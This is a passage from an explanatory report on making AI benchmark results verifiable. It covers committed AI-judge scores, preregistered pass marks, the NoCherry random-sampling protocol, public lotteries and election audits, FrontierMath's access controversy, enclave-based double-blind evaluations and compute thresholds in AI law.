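The organisers could run downloadable models on their own computers, but they would have to reach most commercial models over the internet, and a company could change its model or give it undisclosed tools. Cruz and Aji would report those results separately, as less certain, and would repeat some questions to detect changes. They also accept that with only a handful of tasks, the ranking may depend on which skills the committee happened to include.

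Their paper is a proposal that has not been piloted. First Proof's second and third rounds come close to what it proposes, since they combined unpublished problems, publicly available models, central testing and full publication. But First Proof covers only mathematics, and its entrants know they will have to write proofs.

### Committing an AI judge to its score

First Proof hid the systems' names from its referees, but outsiders have to take the organisers' word for this. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) proposes a way to show that a judge fixed its score before learning which model wrote the answer. The judge, also a language model, scores an unnamed answer and posts a salted commitment to the score on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to rewrite. The model that wrote the answer reveals its identity only after this. The judge then opens its commitment,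 and a program on the blockchain checks it.

A small pilot tested whether AI judges mark answers differently when they see the name of the model that wrote them. Seven models marked three models' answers to 58 questions, once without names and once with them, and no model marked its own answers. With names shown, GLM 5.1 gave Sarvam M's answers 7 more points on questions about the international contest over computer chips, and Llama 3.3 70B gave GPT OSS 120B's answers 1.56 more points on nine political questions.

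This is weak evidence, because the pilot made many comparisons. Seven judges and three authors form 18 pairs once self-marking is excluded, and Pardasani and Singh tested each pair on both factual and subjective questions, making 36 tests. If names made no difference, about two of the 36 would be significant at the 5% level by chance, and three were. The smallest p-value (the probability of a gap at least that large if names had no effect) was 0.0042, whereas a Bonferroni correction for 36 tests would require less than 0.0014. The larger gaps came from smaller groups of questions, which add further comparisons. If Pardasani and Singh had preregistered one of these comparisons, it would deserve more weight.

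The scheme can't show that a judge didn't know who the author was. The person running the test could tell the judge privately, or could run the test several times and commit only to the preferred score. A judge might also recognise a model by its style, as Pardasani and Singh acknowledge. Their demonstration used Anvil, a program that simulates a blockchain on the developer's own computer, so it gave outsiders no independent evidence of the date.

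### Registering pass marks and test plans

A company that says its model passed a test with 85% usually states the pass mark in the same document as the result, so readers can't tell which came first. PRML, a file format from the Estonian company Falsify, is meant to settle only that question. Its developer describes it in a funding appeal on Manifund, a website for financing projects. Before the test, the tester records the pass mark and other details in a nine-field file and gets a trusted timestamp for the file's hash. Afterwards, anyone can check the file and whether the result met the pass mark.

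The developer claims only that this proves "the bar was locked first". PRML doesn't yet link the file to evidence from the test run, which the developer considers the main technical gap. As with other commitments, outsiders would also need to see every registration, not just the one the tester shows them.

The developer has also set a condition for continuing the project. Falsify will stop investing in it unless, by 1 February 2027, someone requires a PRML record before accepting an evaluation, pays for work that uses the format, or builds it into a testing framework. The appeal originally gave a deadline of 1 December 2026 and a narrower criterion, and a correction dated 29 August discloses both changes. Preregistration allows changes of plan, but it lets readers see them and decide whether the reasons are good enough.

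By late August, PRML had no outside funding and no paying users. An assurance firm had told the developer that its assessment plans fix the criteria before testing. That may be enough for the firm's clients, but it doesn't help outsiders who never see the plans. The developer also read all 29 published case studies from a testing programme backed by the Singapore government, which asks participants to publish their pass thresholds. Only three gave enough information to work out what counted as a pass, and only one gave an explicit number. The developer has an interest in finding such gaps, but has published the assessment of each document so others can check it.

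Under PREP-Eval, a protocol by María Victoria Carro, Ryan Burnell and colleagues, evaluators also write a time-stamped preregistration. Some evidence of how common this is comes from *Evaluation Cards*, in which Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) assembled a database from public records on 635 benchmarks. The database has a field for a link to a preregistration, and they report that 0.0% of the benchmarks have an entry there. That means none, since a single entry would have rounded to 0.2%.

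The zero doesn't prove that nobody preregistered anything. Reuel and colleagues drew mainly on existing databases, which may not record such links. The other field they report at 0.0%, which records whether a benchmark is still maintained, depends on developers volunteering the information. Both fields may be empty partly because they are new. But the same records lack the temperature setting for 94% of results, and testers who don't publish such a basic setting are unlikely to have published a detailed plan in advance.

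### The experience of clinical trials

Medicine has required preregistration for much longer. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%), when researchers had to register that measure in advance.

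One likely reason is that the earlier researchers could look at their data before deciding which measure to call the main one. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one measure, it has a 40% chance of appearing to work on at least one of ten independent measures. But standard treatment for heart disease also improved, which left less room for new drugs to help, and researchers may have become more willing to publish disappointing results. Registration therefore probably explains only part of the fall.

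Someone also has to compare the published report with the registered plan, since the outcomes reported for a trial sometimes differ from those registered. In *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End Points of Randomized Trials*, Jones, Adams and colleagues set up an experiment at 13 medical journals to test whether showing reviewers the registry entries would reduce these discrepancies.

Medical journals could enforce registration because researchers need to publish in them. From 2005, leading journals refused to publish new trials that had not been registered at the start. AI companies can announce scores on their own websites, so the pressure to register would have to come from customers, leaderboards or regulators.

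Even if AI companies registered their tests, a timestamp would prove less than it does in medicine. A large heart trial takes years and costs millions, so researchers can't run one privately before registering it. An AI company may be able to pilot a benchmark privately in an afternoon. A sealed exam prevents this because the company doesn't have the questions.

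## NoCherry, a protocol for sampling a private benchmark at random

First Proof publishes its problems after each round and then has to find new ones. An owner who wants to reuse a benchmark has to keep the questions secret so that developers can't train models on them. As Cruz and Aji note, a private test lacks the openness outsiders need to audit its results. The owner can publish a few questions to show that they are clear and have correct answers, but readers can't tell whether those questions are typical or the owner picked the best ones. Hiring an auditor to choose which questions to publish only helps readers who trust the auditor.

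NoCherry, which Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff presented in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026), uses a randomness beacon to sample questions from a private benchmark. The benchmark's owner has to fix the full list of questions before the beacon issues the value that determines the sample.

### From a private file to a public sample

Take a benchmark of 1,000 questions whose owner has agreed to reveal 100. The procedure has seven steps.

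1. The owner hashes each question's file to get h, adds a random salt s and a fixed label, and hashes again: c = SHA-256(label‖s‖h). As in other commitments, the salt stops outsiders from testing guesses.
2. The owner puts the 1,000 values of c in a list, adds the share of questions to reveal, a name for the audit and the number of a beacon round, and signs the whole list digitally.
3. The owner sends the signed list to several servers with independent operators. Each server records when the list arrived. The servers never see the unrevealed questions.
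4. The beacon issues its value for the chosen round. NoCherry uses drand, a network whose members jointly produce a new value every three seconds. Nobody can predict or choose the value unless enough members collude.
5. Each server combines that value with the hash of the signed list, uses the result to shuffle the list, and takes 100 entries. It then returns a signed receipt with the arrival time, the beacon value and the selection.
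6. The owner publishes the 100 selected questions and their salts.
7. Anyone can check the signatures and the beacon value, confirm that the list arrived first, repeat the shuffle and hash the revealed questions. If a selected question is missing, the audit fails.

The last step works offline, even if the servers have since shut down. It also takes little computation. For a list of 100,000 questions, a laptop checked a receipt in about an eighth of a second.

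### Why the signed list names the beacon round

A simpler rule, in which each server uses the next beacon value after the list arrives, could let the owner choose between two properly signed samples. The list reaches different servers at slightly different moments. If the beacon issues a value in between, the servers will use different values and almost always select different questions.

Karamuk and colleagues tried this simpler rule with three servers and the live beacon. The servers disagreed in 19 of 60 trials when the arrivals were spread over one second, and in every trial when the spread was three seconds.

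NoCherry therefore has the owner write the number of the current round, a, into the list before signing it. Every server must use round a + 2. A server that receives the list too late must refuse it rather than switch to another round. In 630 trials of this rule, all 807 accepted submissions used the correct round.

Some trials failed because the owner has only two to five seconds after signing to reach every server. When the owner's software took the current round number from a public relay, which often lagged, all three servers accepted the list in 39 of 70 trials. Checking the relay against the computer's own clock raised this to 126 of 140. The other 14 failed because the researchers had deliberately spread the list's arrivals at the servers over at least two and a half seconds.

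The round number doesn't prove when the owner signed the list. The beacon's schedule is public, so an owner could wait for a value, prepare a list that suits it and write in the number of a past round. An honest server would refuse that list, but a dishonest one could accept it and record a false arrival time. Readers should therefore decide in advance which servers they require and insist on a receipt from each, so that an owner would have to corrupt all of them to backdate a list.

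### The odds of catching bad questions

Suppose that ten of the 1,000 questions are bad, perhaps because the answer key is wrong. The owner escapes if all ten are among the 900 that stay secret. The chance of that is

900/1,000 × 899/999 × … × 891/991 ≈ 0.35.

The owner can improve these odds by redrawing. Changing one salt or the order of the questions produces a different signed list, and so a different sample. The owner could register five versions for the same beacon round and publish only a receipt whose sample contains no bad questions. Each sample contains a bad question with probability 0.65, so all five do with probability 0.65⁵, or 0.12, and the owner has at least one clean sample to publish with probability 0.88.

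| Bad questions among 1,000 | Chance of escaping with one draw | Chance of escaping with five hidden draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99.999% |
| 5 | 59% | 99% |
| 10 | 35% | 88% |
| 50 | 0.45% | 2.2% |

An owner who kept redrawing would need about three attempts on average with ten bad questions, and about 220 with fifty. Even 220 attempts would take very little computing, since a laptop salted and hashed 100,000 questions in a fifth of a second.

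If the sample was drawn only once, a clean sample of 100 is good evidence that fewer than 3% of the questions are bad, because if 29 were bad, at least one would appear in the sample more than 95% of the time. It is poor evidence that none are bad, but the 3% bound is enough for many purposes, since ten wrong answers in the answer key can change a model's score by at most one percentage point.

A larger benchmark needs a larger sample to give the same chance of catching at least one of ten bad questions. With 10,000 questions, the owner would have to reveal 1,000. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every bad question they see. If they recognised only half, an owner with ten bad questions would go undetected about 60% of the time with a single draw.

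A penalty can deter cheating even when the chance of detection is small. If one question is bad and the audit reveals 10% of the questions, the owner gets caught one time in ten. An owner who cares only about the average outcome then has no incentive to cheat once the penalty is nine times the gain. But if the owner can secretly draw five samples and choose which one to reveal, they get caught only if all five include the bad question, and the penalty would have to be 99,999 times the gain. No realistic penalty is that large, so the protocol has to prevent redrawing.

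### One registration per name

NoCherry does this by allowing one registration per name. The name consists of the owner's public key, a title for the series of audits and a number within that series. An auditor, meaning anyone who intends to rely on the sample, agrees with the owner beforehand on the name and the required servers. Each server accepts only one list under that name, and the auditor demands a receipt for the same list from every required server.

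A single honest server is enough to enforce this. Once it has signed for one version of the list, it won't sign for any other, so no other version can collect all the receipts. The owner gains nothing by registering different versions with different servers, because no version will then have a complete set.

The owner could still abandon a bad draw. Anyone who has the list can work out the sample as soon as the beacon issues its value, and the owner may be the only one who has both the list and a reason to look. If the sample contains bad questions, the owner could claim that a server was down and ask to start again under a new name. The excuse would be believable because servers sometimes fail.

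The auditor therefore asks each required server directly which list it holds. If any server holds a list the owner signed under the agreed name, the owner must complete that audit or fail it. The owner may use a new name only if every server answers and none holds a list under the old name.

Under this rule, an honest owner can fail the audit because of a technical fault. In each of the 14 failed trials, at least one server had accepted the list, so the owner would have failed the audit and could not have tried again. Requiring more servers makes collusion harder but adds more machines that can break down. Choosing a later beacon round would give the owner more time to reach all the servers.

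The rule also doesn't cover names the auditor hasn't heard of. An owner can easily create new signing keys, so they could run one audit under each of five keys and show the auditor only the best result. Preventing this requires tying each key to an identifiable organisation, which the protocol leaves to its users.

### The internet standards committee's lottery

Most of NoCherry's ideas come from earlier public draws. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, chooses ten members of its nominations committee by lot each year. In the early 1990s a member of the clergy drew the names from a container, and in 1996 the chair's spouse drew them. The IETF switched to a calculation the following year. Eastlake (2004), *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection*, describes the current method. The chair publishes a numbered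 list of volunteers, announces which future lottery results will decide the selection, and gives an exact formula.

In July 2026, the IETF had 168 volunteers for ten places on its nominating committee (NomCom). In the IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Volunteer Selection Process* (2026), the chair named upcoming lottery draws in New Zealand, the United States, Europe and Western Australia. The IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 10/10 Volunteers* (2026) gives the results and the calculation. The chair sorted each lottery's numbers, joined them into one string and hashed it repeatedly with a counter. Dividing the first hash by 168 leaves a remainder of 20, and adding one gives volunteer number 21. The chair needed 13 names to fill the ten places, because a rule allowing only two members from any organisation meant skipping three Huawei employees.

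Timing matters here as it does in NoCherry. If people can still contest the list after the lottery results are out, someone could work out who will win and challenge a name to change the outcome. In 2025, after complaints about the dates, the chair moved every draw to after the deadline for contesting the list, as announced in the IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Volunteer Selection Process* (2025).

In 2006 the chair, Andrew Lange, redid a completed draw. He explained why in a message called *Selection Process Reset*, which Farber (2006) forwarded to another mailing list. The list of volunteers had come out late and included an ineligible person. The draw had not picked that person, but Lange removed the name and drew again using a later day's stock market figures, "to remove any doubt". Only two of the ten people picked in the first draw were picked again in the second.

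John Klensin, in an email exchange with Phillip Hallam-Baker (2006), objected that a second draw is unbiased only if somebody decides to hold it before seeing the first result. He argued that once someone can accept or reject a result after seeing it, the selection is no longer strictly random, even if that person means well. John Leslie, replying to Lange's announcement (2006), thought that skipping the ineligible name after the draw would have been just as random, and that restarting would inevitably make people suspect that somebody disliked the result.

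Eastlake had recommended the same thing two years earlier. The chair should never renumber a published list, because removing even one name changes the divisor and can change every selection. If the draw picks someone ineligible, the chair should skip that person and take the next. Nothing suggests that Lange disliked his first committee, but a chair who did could have given the same reasons. NoCherry's ban on retries after a server failure is harsh, but it removes this kind of discretion.

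People can also influence the result by declining to serve, if they know who is next in line. To address this, Eastlake's 2024 draft revision, which has since expired, proposed that the organiser fix a secret random value before the draw and use values derived from it to reshuffle the remaining names whenever somebody declined.

### Ballots, checkpoints and visas

Election officials check vote counts with a similar procedure called a risk-limiting audit. They examine randomly chosen paper ballots and count all the ballots by hand unless the sample supports the reported winner strongly enough. The course notes *Auditing Elections* define the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong result. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Election Rules* (2024) cap the limit at 5% for statewide contests when officials compare individual ballots with the machine's records.

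Colorado officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice at a public meeting in November 2025 to make a 20-digit random seed, according to the Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election*. Colorado has audited every election since 2017 and, the department reports, has never found a discrepancy caused by a malfunctioning voting system. In Georgia's May 2026 audit, twenty participants rolled one die each (Homan, 2026, *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month’s election*). *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed*, from the Orange County Registrar of Voters in California, explains how observers can reproduce the sample from the seed and the ballot manifest, a list of where the ballots are.

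Redrawing is difficult at these meetings because everyone in the room would see a second roll. NoCherry needs servers and names because the owner of a private benchmark works alone at a computer, where nobody would see a redraw. An election audit can also correct the result by replacing the machine count with a full hand count. A NoCherry audit that finds bad questions only shows that something is wrong with the benchmark.

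Some selections have to stay unpredictable to the people they affect. Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) describes a scheme for choosing which airline passengers to search. Each morning, the security agency commits to a secret number R and then rolls dice in public to get a second number, S. The sum of the two determines who is searched. Passengers can't predict the result because they don't know R, and the agency can't control it because the dice come after the commitment. At the end of the day, the agency reveals R so that passengers can check its decisions. A benchmark owner doesn't need a secret like R, because predicting the sample is harmless once the list is fixed.

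In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) apply their proposals for automated decisions by governments and companies to the lottery for US diversity visas. They point out that an official drawing balls from a tumbler can make only a few draws an hour, whereas a computer can try thousands or millions of outcomes in minutes. Publishing the source code doesn't solve this, because nobody can tell from the code which run produced the announced winners. They conclude that the random inputs must be outside the control of anyone with an interest in the result, and that the first run must be binding.

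Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) applied these ideas to AI tests in *Benchmarking is Broken*, which proposes a system called PeerBench. Contributors commit to their questions and scoring programs in advance. While a test is in use, public randomness determines which questions reviewers may inspect, and they see them only in a form that is hard to copy, such as images. When the test is retired, PeerBench publishes all of it, and anyone can compare it with the commitment. Contributors put down a deposit that they lose if they cheat.

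Glinka and Wolff also worked on PeerBench, and NoCherry is a detailed version of PeerBench's random inspection. Karamuk and colleagues contrast NoCherry with TRUCE, an earlier system in which the owner also commits to each question but the auditor supplies the random numbers. Third parties can't check the draw, so they have to trust the auditor.

### Questions missing from the list

A NoCherry audit covers only the questions on the signed list. The owner could leave 100 bad questions off the list and still use them to test models, and no sample would include them. Election audits have the same gap, so officials check separately that the set of ballots is complete. For a benchmark, whoever runs the test could check every question against the list, but NoCherry doesn't include this step.

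A random sample also can't show whether the owner chose the questions fairly. Wohnig and colleagues imagine two equally good models that each solve half of a large pool of questions. If the owner keeps only the questions that model A solves and model B doesn't, A will score 100% and B zero. Every question in the sample might still be clear and correct, so an auditor would find nothing wrong. They make a similar complaint about Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test. Its organisers kept only questions that a chosen group of models had failed, which puts those models at the same disadvantage as First Proof's screening did.

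Each audit also makes some of the benchmark's secret questions public. If the owner ran seven separate audits of the same list of 1,000 questions and revealed 100 each time, more than half of the questions would probably become public.

Karamuk and colleagues outline their security arguments but don't give full proofs. They ran their experiments on local servers, so they haven't measured delays across the internet or differences between independent clocks. A public log of all registrations would make it easier to notice if a server hid some, but they have left that for later. Nobody has used the current version in production. The researchers plan to use it first for a video benchmark whose private test cases belong to several institutions. Each institution would join by invitation and run one server under its own name.

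## FrontierMath, double-blind testing and who sees a private test

An audit like NoCherry can show whether a private benchmark's questions are sound, but not whether a developer has already seen them. Readers also need a record of who could see which parts of the test, and from what date. For FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, this information became public only after the company with access had announced a record score. In 2026, Google DeepMind and four partners tried to test a private model on private questions without either side seeing what the other kept private.

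### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and a program checks the final answer. Fortune (2025) reported that the problems were all "new and unpublished", so that no model would have been trained on them. More than 60 mathematicians contributed. They signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to email the problems or work on them in online editors.

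On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, against a previous best of 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The same day, Epoch AI added a line to its FrontierMath paper that thanked OpenAI for "support in creating the benchmark" but didn't mention access to the problems.

The funding became widely known in January 2025 through *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. The writer had also heard second-hand that OpenAI could see the problems and answers. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, confirmed in a reply that OpenAI could see a large fraction of them. He said that the contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing the funding or the access, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had agreed verbally not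 to train on the problems.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives further details. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. It could see the statements and solutions of all but 50, and for those 50 it would receive only the statements. Epoch AI asked for permission to name OpenAI before the November announcement, but received it only shortly before the launch of o3. The contract never stopped Epoch AI from telling contributors that an AI company was paying, but Epoch AI told only some of them. OpenAI's secrecy therefore explains why the public didn't know about the funding, but not why so many of the mathematicians didn't.

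Epoch AI could not use the 50 held-out problems to check the December score because it was still preparing them. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that OpenAI had tested o3 itself and that Epoch AI had not yet verified the result, though he personally believed the score was genuine. Neither the LessWrong post nor Epoch AI presented evidence that OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems, and OpenAI denied having used them to guide its development.

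Outsiders couldn't check the verbal agreement, and it covered only training. Commenters on the post pointed out that a developer can also benefit by testing many small or unfinished models on the problems and keeping whatever changes help. Other companies couldn't do this, because Epoch AI needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

Even a finished set of 50 held-out problems would reveal only a large exaggeration in a model's score. If a model can solve 25% of problems of this kind and has gained nothing from access, luck would typically move its score by about 6 points either way on the 50 problems and by about 3 points on the other 250. A gap of up to 13 points between the two scores would be unremarkable. OpenAI's staff, or a later model, could also work out the missing solutions from the problem statements.

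Epoch AI could have avoided most of the dispute by stating in November 2024 that OpenAI had paid for the problems and could see most of the solutions. It needed to secure the right to disclose this before signing the contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends requiring auditors of AI companies to disclose their financial relationships. Disclosing the funding alone would not have been enough here, since Epoch AI acknowledged OpenAI's support in December without revealing what OpenAI could see.

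### Later disclosures and corrections

In *Our funding*, Epoch AI now commits to disclosing sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. It also lists a project to evaluate a Google DeepMind system on FrontierMath and later work with OpenAI, including a 2026 audit of the benchmark's data. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath.

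In a notice dated 11 May 2026 in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. A month later, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

Outsiders had little chance of finding these errors. Only 12 problems are public, and Epoch AI shows models' full working only for public problems. Ten problems drawn at random from the original 350 would have included at least one faulty problem more than 99% of the time, although it might have taken a specialist to notice.

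Epoch AI has also tried using unsolved problems, which have no answers to leak. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 questions that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and four other systems scored zero. A test this hard can't distinguish between most models, so it doesn't replace tests with known answers.

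Epoch AI also has a separate collection of *FrontierMath* open problems. According to the collection's page, Epoch AI charges for access to the programs that check solutions, and promises to grant access uniformly and never exclusively to one customer.

### How an enclave protects both sides

A company whose model is tested over the internet can promise not to keep the questions, but some could still end up in training data by accident. The alternative is to give the evaluator a copy of the model, which companies rarely do because a leak could cost them a very large investment.

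*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's attempt to avoid both risks on 27 August. The partners were the Singapore AI Safety Institute, the privacy software organisation OpenMined, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and MLCommons. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gave the technical details in November.

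The test ran in a secure enclave, where the processor encrypts everything in memory. The processor creates a new key each time the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. No software can read the key, so a cloud company that inspected its own machine's memory would find only encrypted data.

Remote attestation lets a user elsewhere check which software the enclave is running. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control. The chip then signs a report containing these hashes and a fresh random number from the user, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. The user compares the hashes with the expected values.

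Matching hashes prove that the software is unchanged, but the user also needs to know what the software does. Ideally, its source code is public and always compiles to exactly the same program file. Anyone can then read the code, rebuild the program and calculate the expected hash.

In a double-blind test, both sides may have trade secrets in their code as well as in their model or questions. Trask and colleagues therefore let each side black out parts of its code. A tool checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions, such as adding two tables of numbers. None of these functions can send data out of the enclave.

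The procedure has seven steps.

1. The company prepares its model and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares the questions and the code for the test.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. Both sides request an attestation and check it.
4. If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, each can supply a dummy model or test for the other to practise with.
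5. Each side uploads its secret material and its code, with any blacked-out parts.
6. Each side reads the other's visible code, checks the tool's report on the hidden parts and approves the run.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side, or sides, the two have agreed on.

### The pilot with Gemini

The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running in Google's cloud on a machine with one NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. AVERI tested it with questions on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and hate speech. The questions came from the reserve set of MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark, which no model had ever processed. AVERI's staff marked the answers. The Singapore institute ran a separate test of whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class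 AI model*, Google DeepMind could see neither the questions nor the model's answers.

Trask and colleagues give no scores, so the pilot shows that such a test is possible but not how Gemini performed. They cite an NVIDIA figure of less than 5% for the extra computation. They don't give a cost in money, but say the main obstacle is now negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code. In a 2024 rehearsal, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset. The 2026 pilot was a much more serious trial because both sides had something to lose.

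### What attestation can establish

When everything works as designed, attestation shows that particular code ran and that neither side could see the other's secrets. If the code also hashes the model and the questions, the record can show which model was tested on which questions. These guarantees depend on the chip's manufacturer keeping its keys safe and not colluding with the cloud company.

In this pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the company under test, and its services signed and verified the attestation. The evaluators could not inspect all of the code that ran Gemini because some of it was proprietary and rewriting it would have taken too much work. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Google publishes the source code and expected hashes of the enclave's operating system, but outsiders cannot rebuild an identical copy because the process requires private signing keys.

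The evaluators therefore had to trust Google more than the general design requires. They were still better protected than in an ordinary online test, where the service receives the questions in readable form and could keep them by mistake. Here, Google would have had to build a way to extract the questions. Running the enclave in another company's cloud, with a verification service chosen by the evaluator, would reduce this dependence.

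Enclave software can also have security flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of them serious, in a different enclave system. In one case, since corrected, the system loaded some settings after calculating the hash of its software. A malicious insider at Meta could have used those settings to run other code without changing the hash.

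Even a perfect enclave can't check whether a test is any good. It would have run FrontierMath's faulty problems and accurately reported the scores, but the scores would still have been misleading.

It also can't by itself show that customers get the model that took the test. In the seven-step procedure, the company uploads the model after both sides have checked the attestation, so the enclave would have to hash the model separately. The company could publish that hash and run its public service in an enclave that attests to the same hash. A simpler but weaker check would keep the secret questions in the enclave, put the same public questions to both the model there and the public service, and compare the answers statistically.

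Hidden selection is easier to prevent, because each run needs the evaluator's approval and the evaluator can publish the number of runs.

### The need for fresh questions

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a cryptographically certified score can still mislead if the developer knew the test data beforehand. They require fresh test data independent of both the model and its training data.

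The developer should therefore commit to a finished model before it can learn anything about the questions, as in Cruz and Aji's proposed contest. Sealing the answers, as First Proof did, doesn't help if the developer has already seen the questions. Although an enclave can keep new questions secret during a test, it can't undo an earlier leak, so AVERI's use of questions that no model had processed was as important as the encryption.

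If the enclave works, an evaluator can reuse the same questions for later models, which is a big advantage when good questions are expensive. But a developer that received scores for successive versions could still use them to gradually tune its models to the hidden test without reading any questions. The evaluator can limit this by restricting the number of runs and replacing some questions each time.

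### Public and private tests

Public tests let researchers find mistakes, repeat results and work towards a common goal, but they also get into training data. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark questions in about half of the 31 models it examined. In an informal comparison from 2023, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming problems from the website Codeforces but none of ten recent ones.

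Private tests avoid this, but an organisation that sells access or advice to AI companies may shape its test to suit its clients, perhaps without meaning to. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, propose keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public. The design includes what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. Four of their examples show the range of current practice:

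| Test | Questions | Design |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, a US college admissions test | Secret while in use | Public, with studies of how well scores predict college grades |
| NIST's face recognition tests | Secret, often even afterwards | Published protocols, but few details of the tasks |
| Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards | Secret | Only broad categories are public |
| Stanford's HELM benchmark | Public | Public |

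The SAT is closest to what they want, but AI tests need stricter secrecy because an AI company can record every question it receives, while a student remembers only a few. Some AI benchmarks already mix public and private questions. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, for each language AILuminate has 12,000 public practice questions and 12,000 private ones for the official test. Outsiders can use the public half to judge the style and quality of the questions, but they still need a random sample to know whether the private half is similar.

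Truong and colleagues would hide too much. They count the marking rules and the method of combining scores as content, so these would stay secret along with the questions. But Parupudi's experiments showed that the scoring method can change which model comes first. A test's owner can usually publish the marking program and the formula for the overall score without revealing any questions. If publishing a rule would help developers cheat, the owner can publish a salted commitment to it instead.

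They also draw on economic research into why some secrecy helps. In a model by Ederer and colleagues, an employer announces two possible ways of weighting the parts of a job and says it will choose between them at random. Risk-averse workers then spread their effort across the parts instead of concentrating on whichever pays best. This can be better for the employer than fixed, public weights when workers know better than the employer which parts they find easy.

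A benchmark owner could do the same without asking anyone to trust it. It would publish two defensible sets of weights for the test's subjects, wait until the developers had committed to their models, and then use a randomness beacon to pick one of the sets. Every developer would know both sets in advance, but a model that did well under only one would have an even chance of being scored with the other.

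## Safety thresholds in law and company policy

A safety threshold is the value of a measurement at which a law or company policy requires extra precautions. Moving it changes which models get those precautions, whereas a benchmark's owner can let a randomness beacon choose between two sets of weights because either set would do. Lawmakers have mostly based their thresholds on an amount of computation, 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and have published little about why they chose those figures. AI companies have mostly based theirs on dangerous abilities and have revised them several times.

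### What a compute threshold measures

Training compute is the number of additions, multiplications and similar operations that computers perform to train a model. For a language model it is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A model that uses a trillion weights per token and trains on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 operations. A model a tenth of that size takes about 10^25 on the same text.

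Lawmakers count the operations used in training, though these are harmless in themselves, because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. They also count them because a developer can calculate the figure before training starts, when there is no model yet to test for dangerous abilities.

### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if it learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA. The order contains no reasons for either number. Both were to apply only until the Commerce Department wrote its own criteria, which it had to keep up to date. GPT-4, the best-known model of the time, had taken about 2 × 10^25 operations by outside estimates, a fifth of the main threshold. In September 2024 the department proposed a reporting rule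 with the same 10^26 threshold, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as a systemic risk unless its developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such threshold, and negotiators agreed on one in the final talks in December 2023. The Commission has explained that 10^25 covered the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, whose capabilities were not yet well understood. A somewhat higher or lower number would have covered the same two models, so this reason explains only roughly where the threshold lies. The Commission can amend the number without a new law, and can also designate models that fall below it.

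California used the American figure. Its first bill, SB 1047, defined the models it covered by both 10^26 operations and a training cost of more than $100 million. According to LegiPlex's summary, a state agency would have updated the definition by regulation every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. According to the California Assembly's July 2025 analysis of its successor, he wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and convened a group of experts. Their June 2025 report gave reasons for using compute, preferably alongside other measures, but did not recommend a number.

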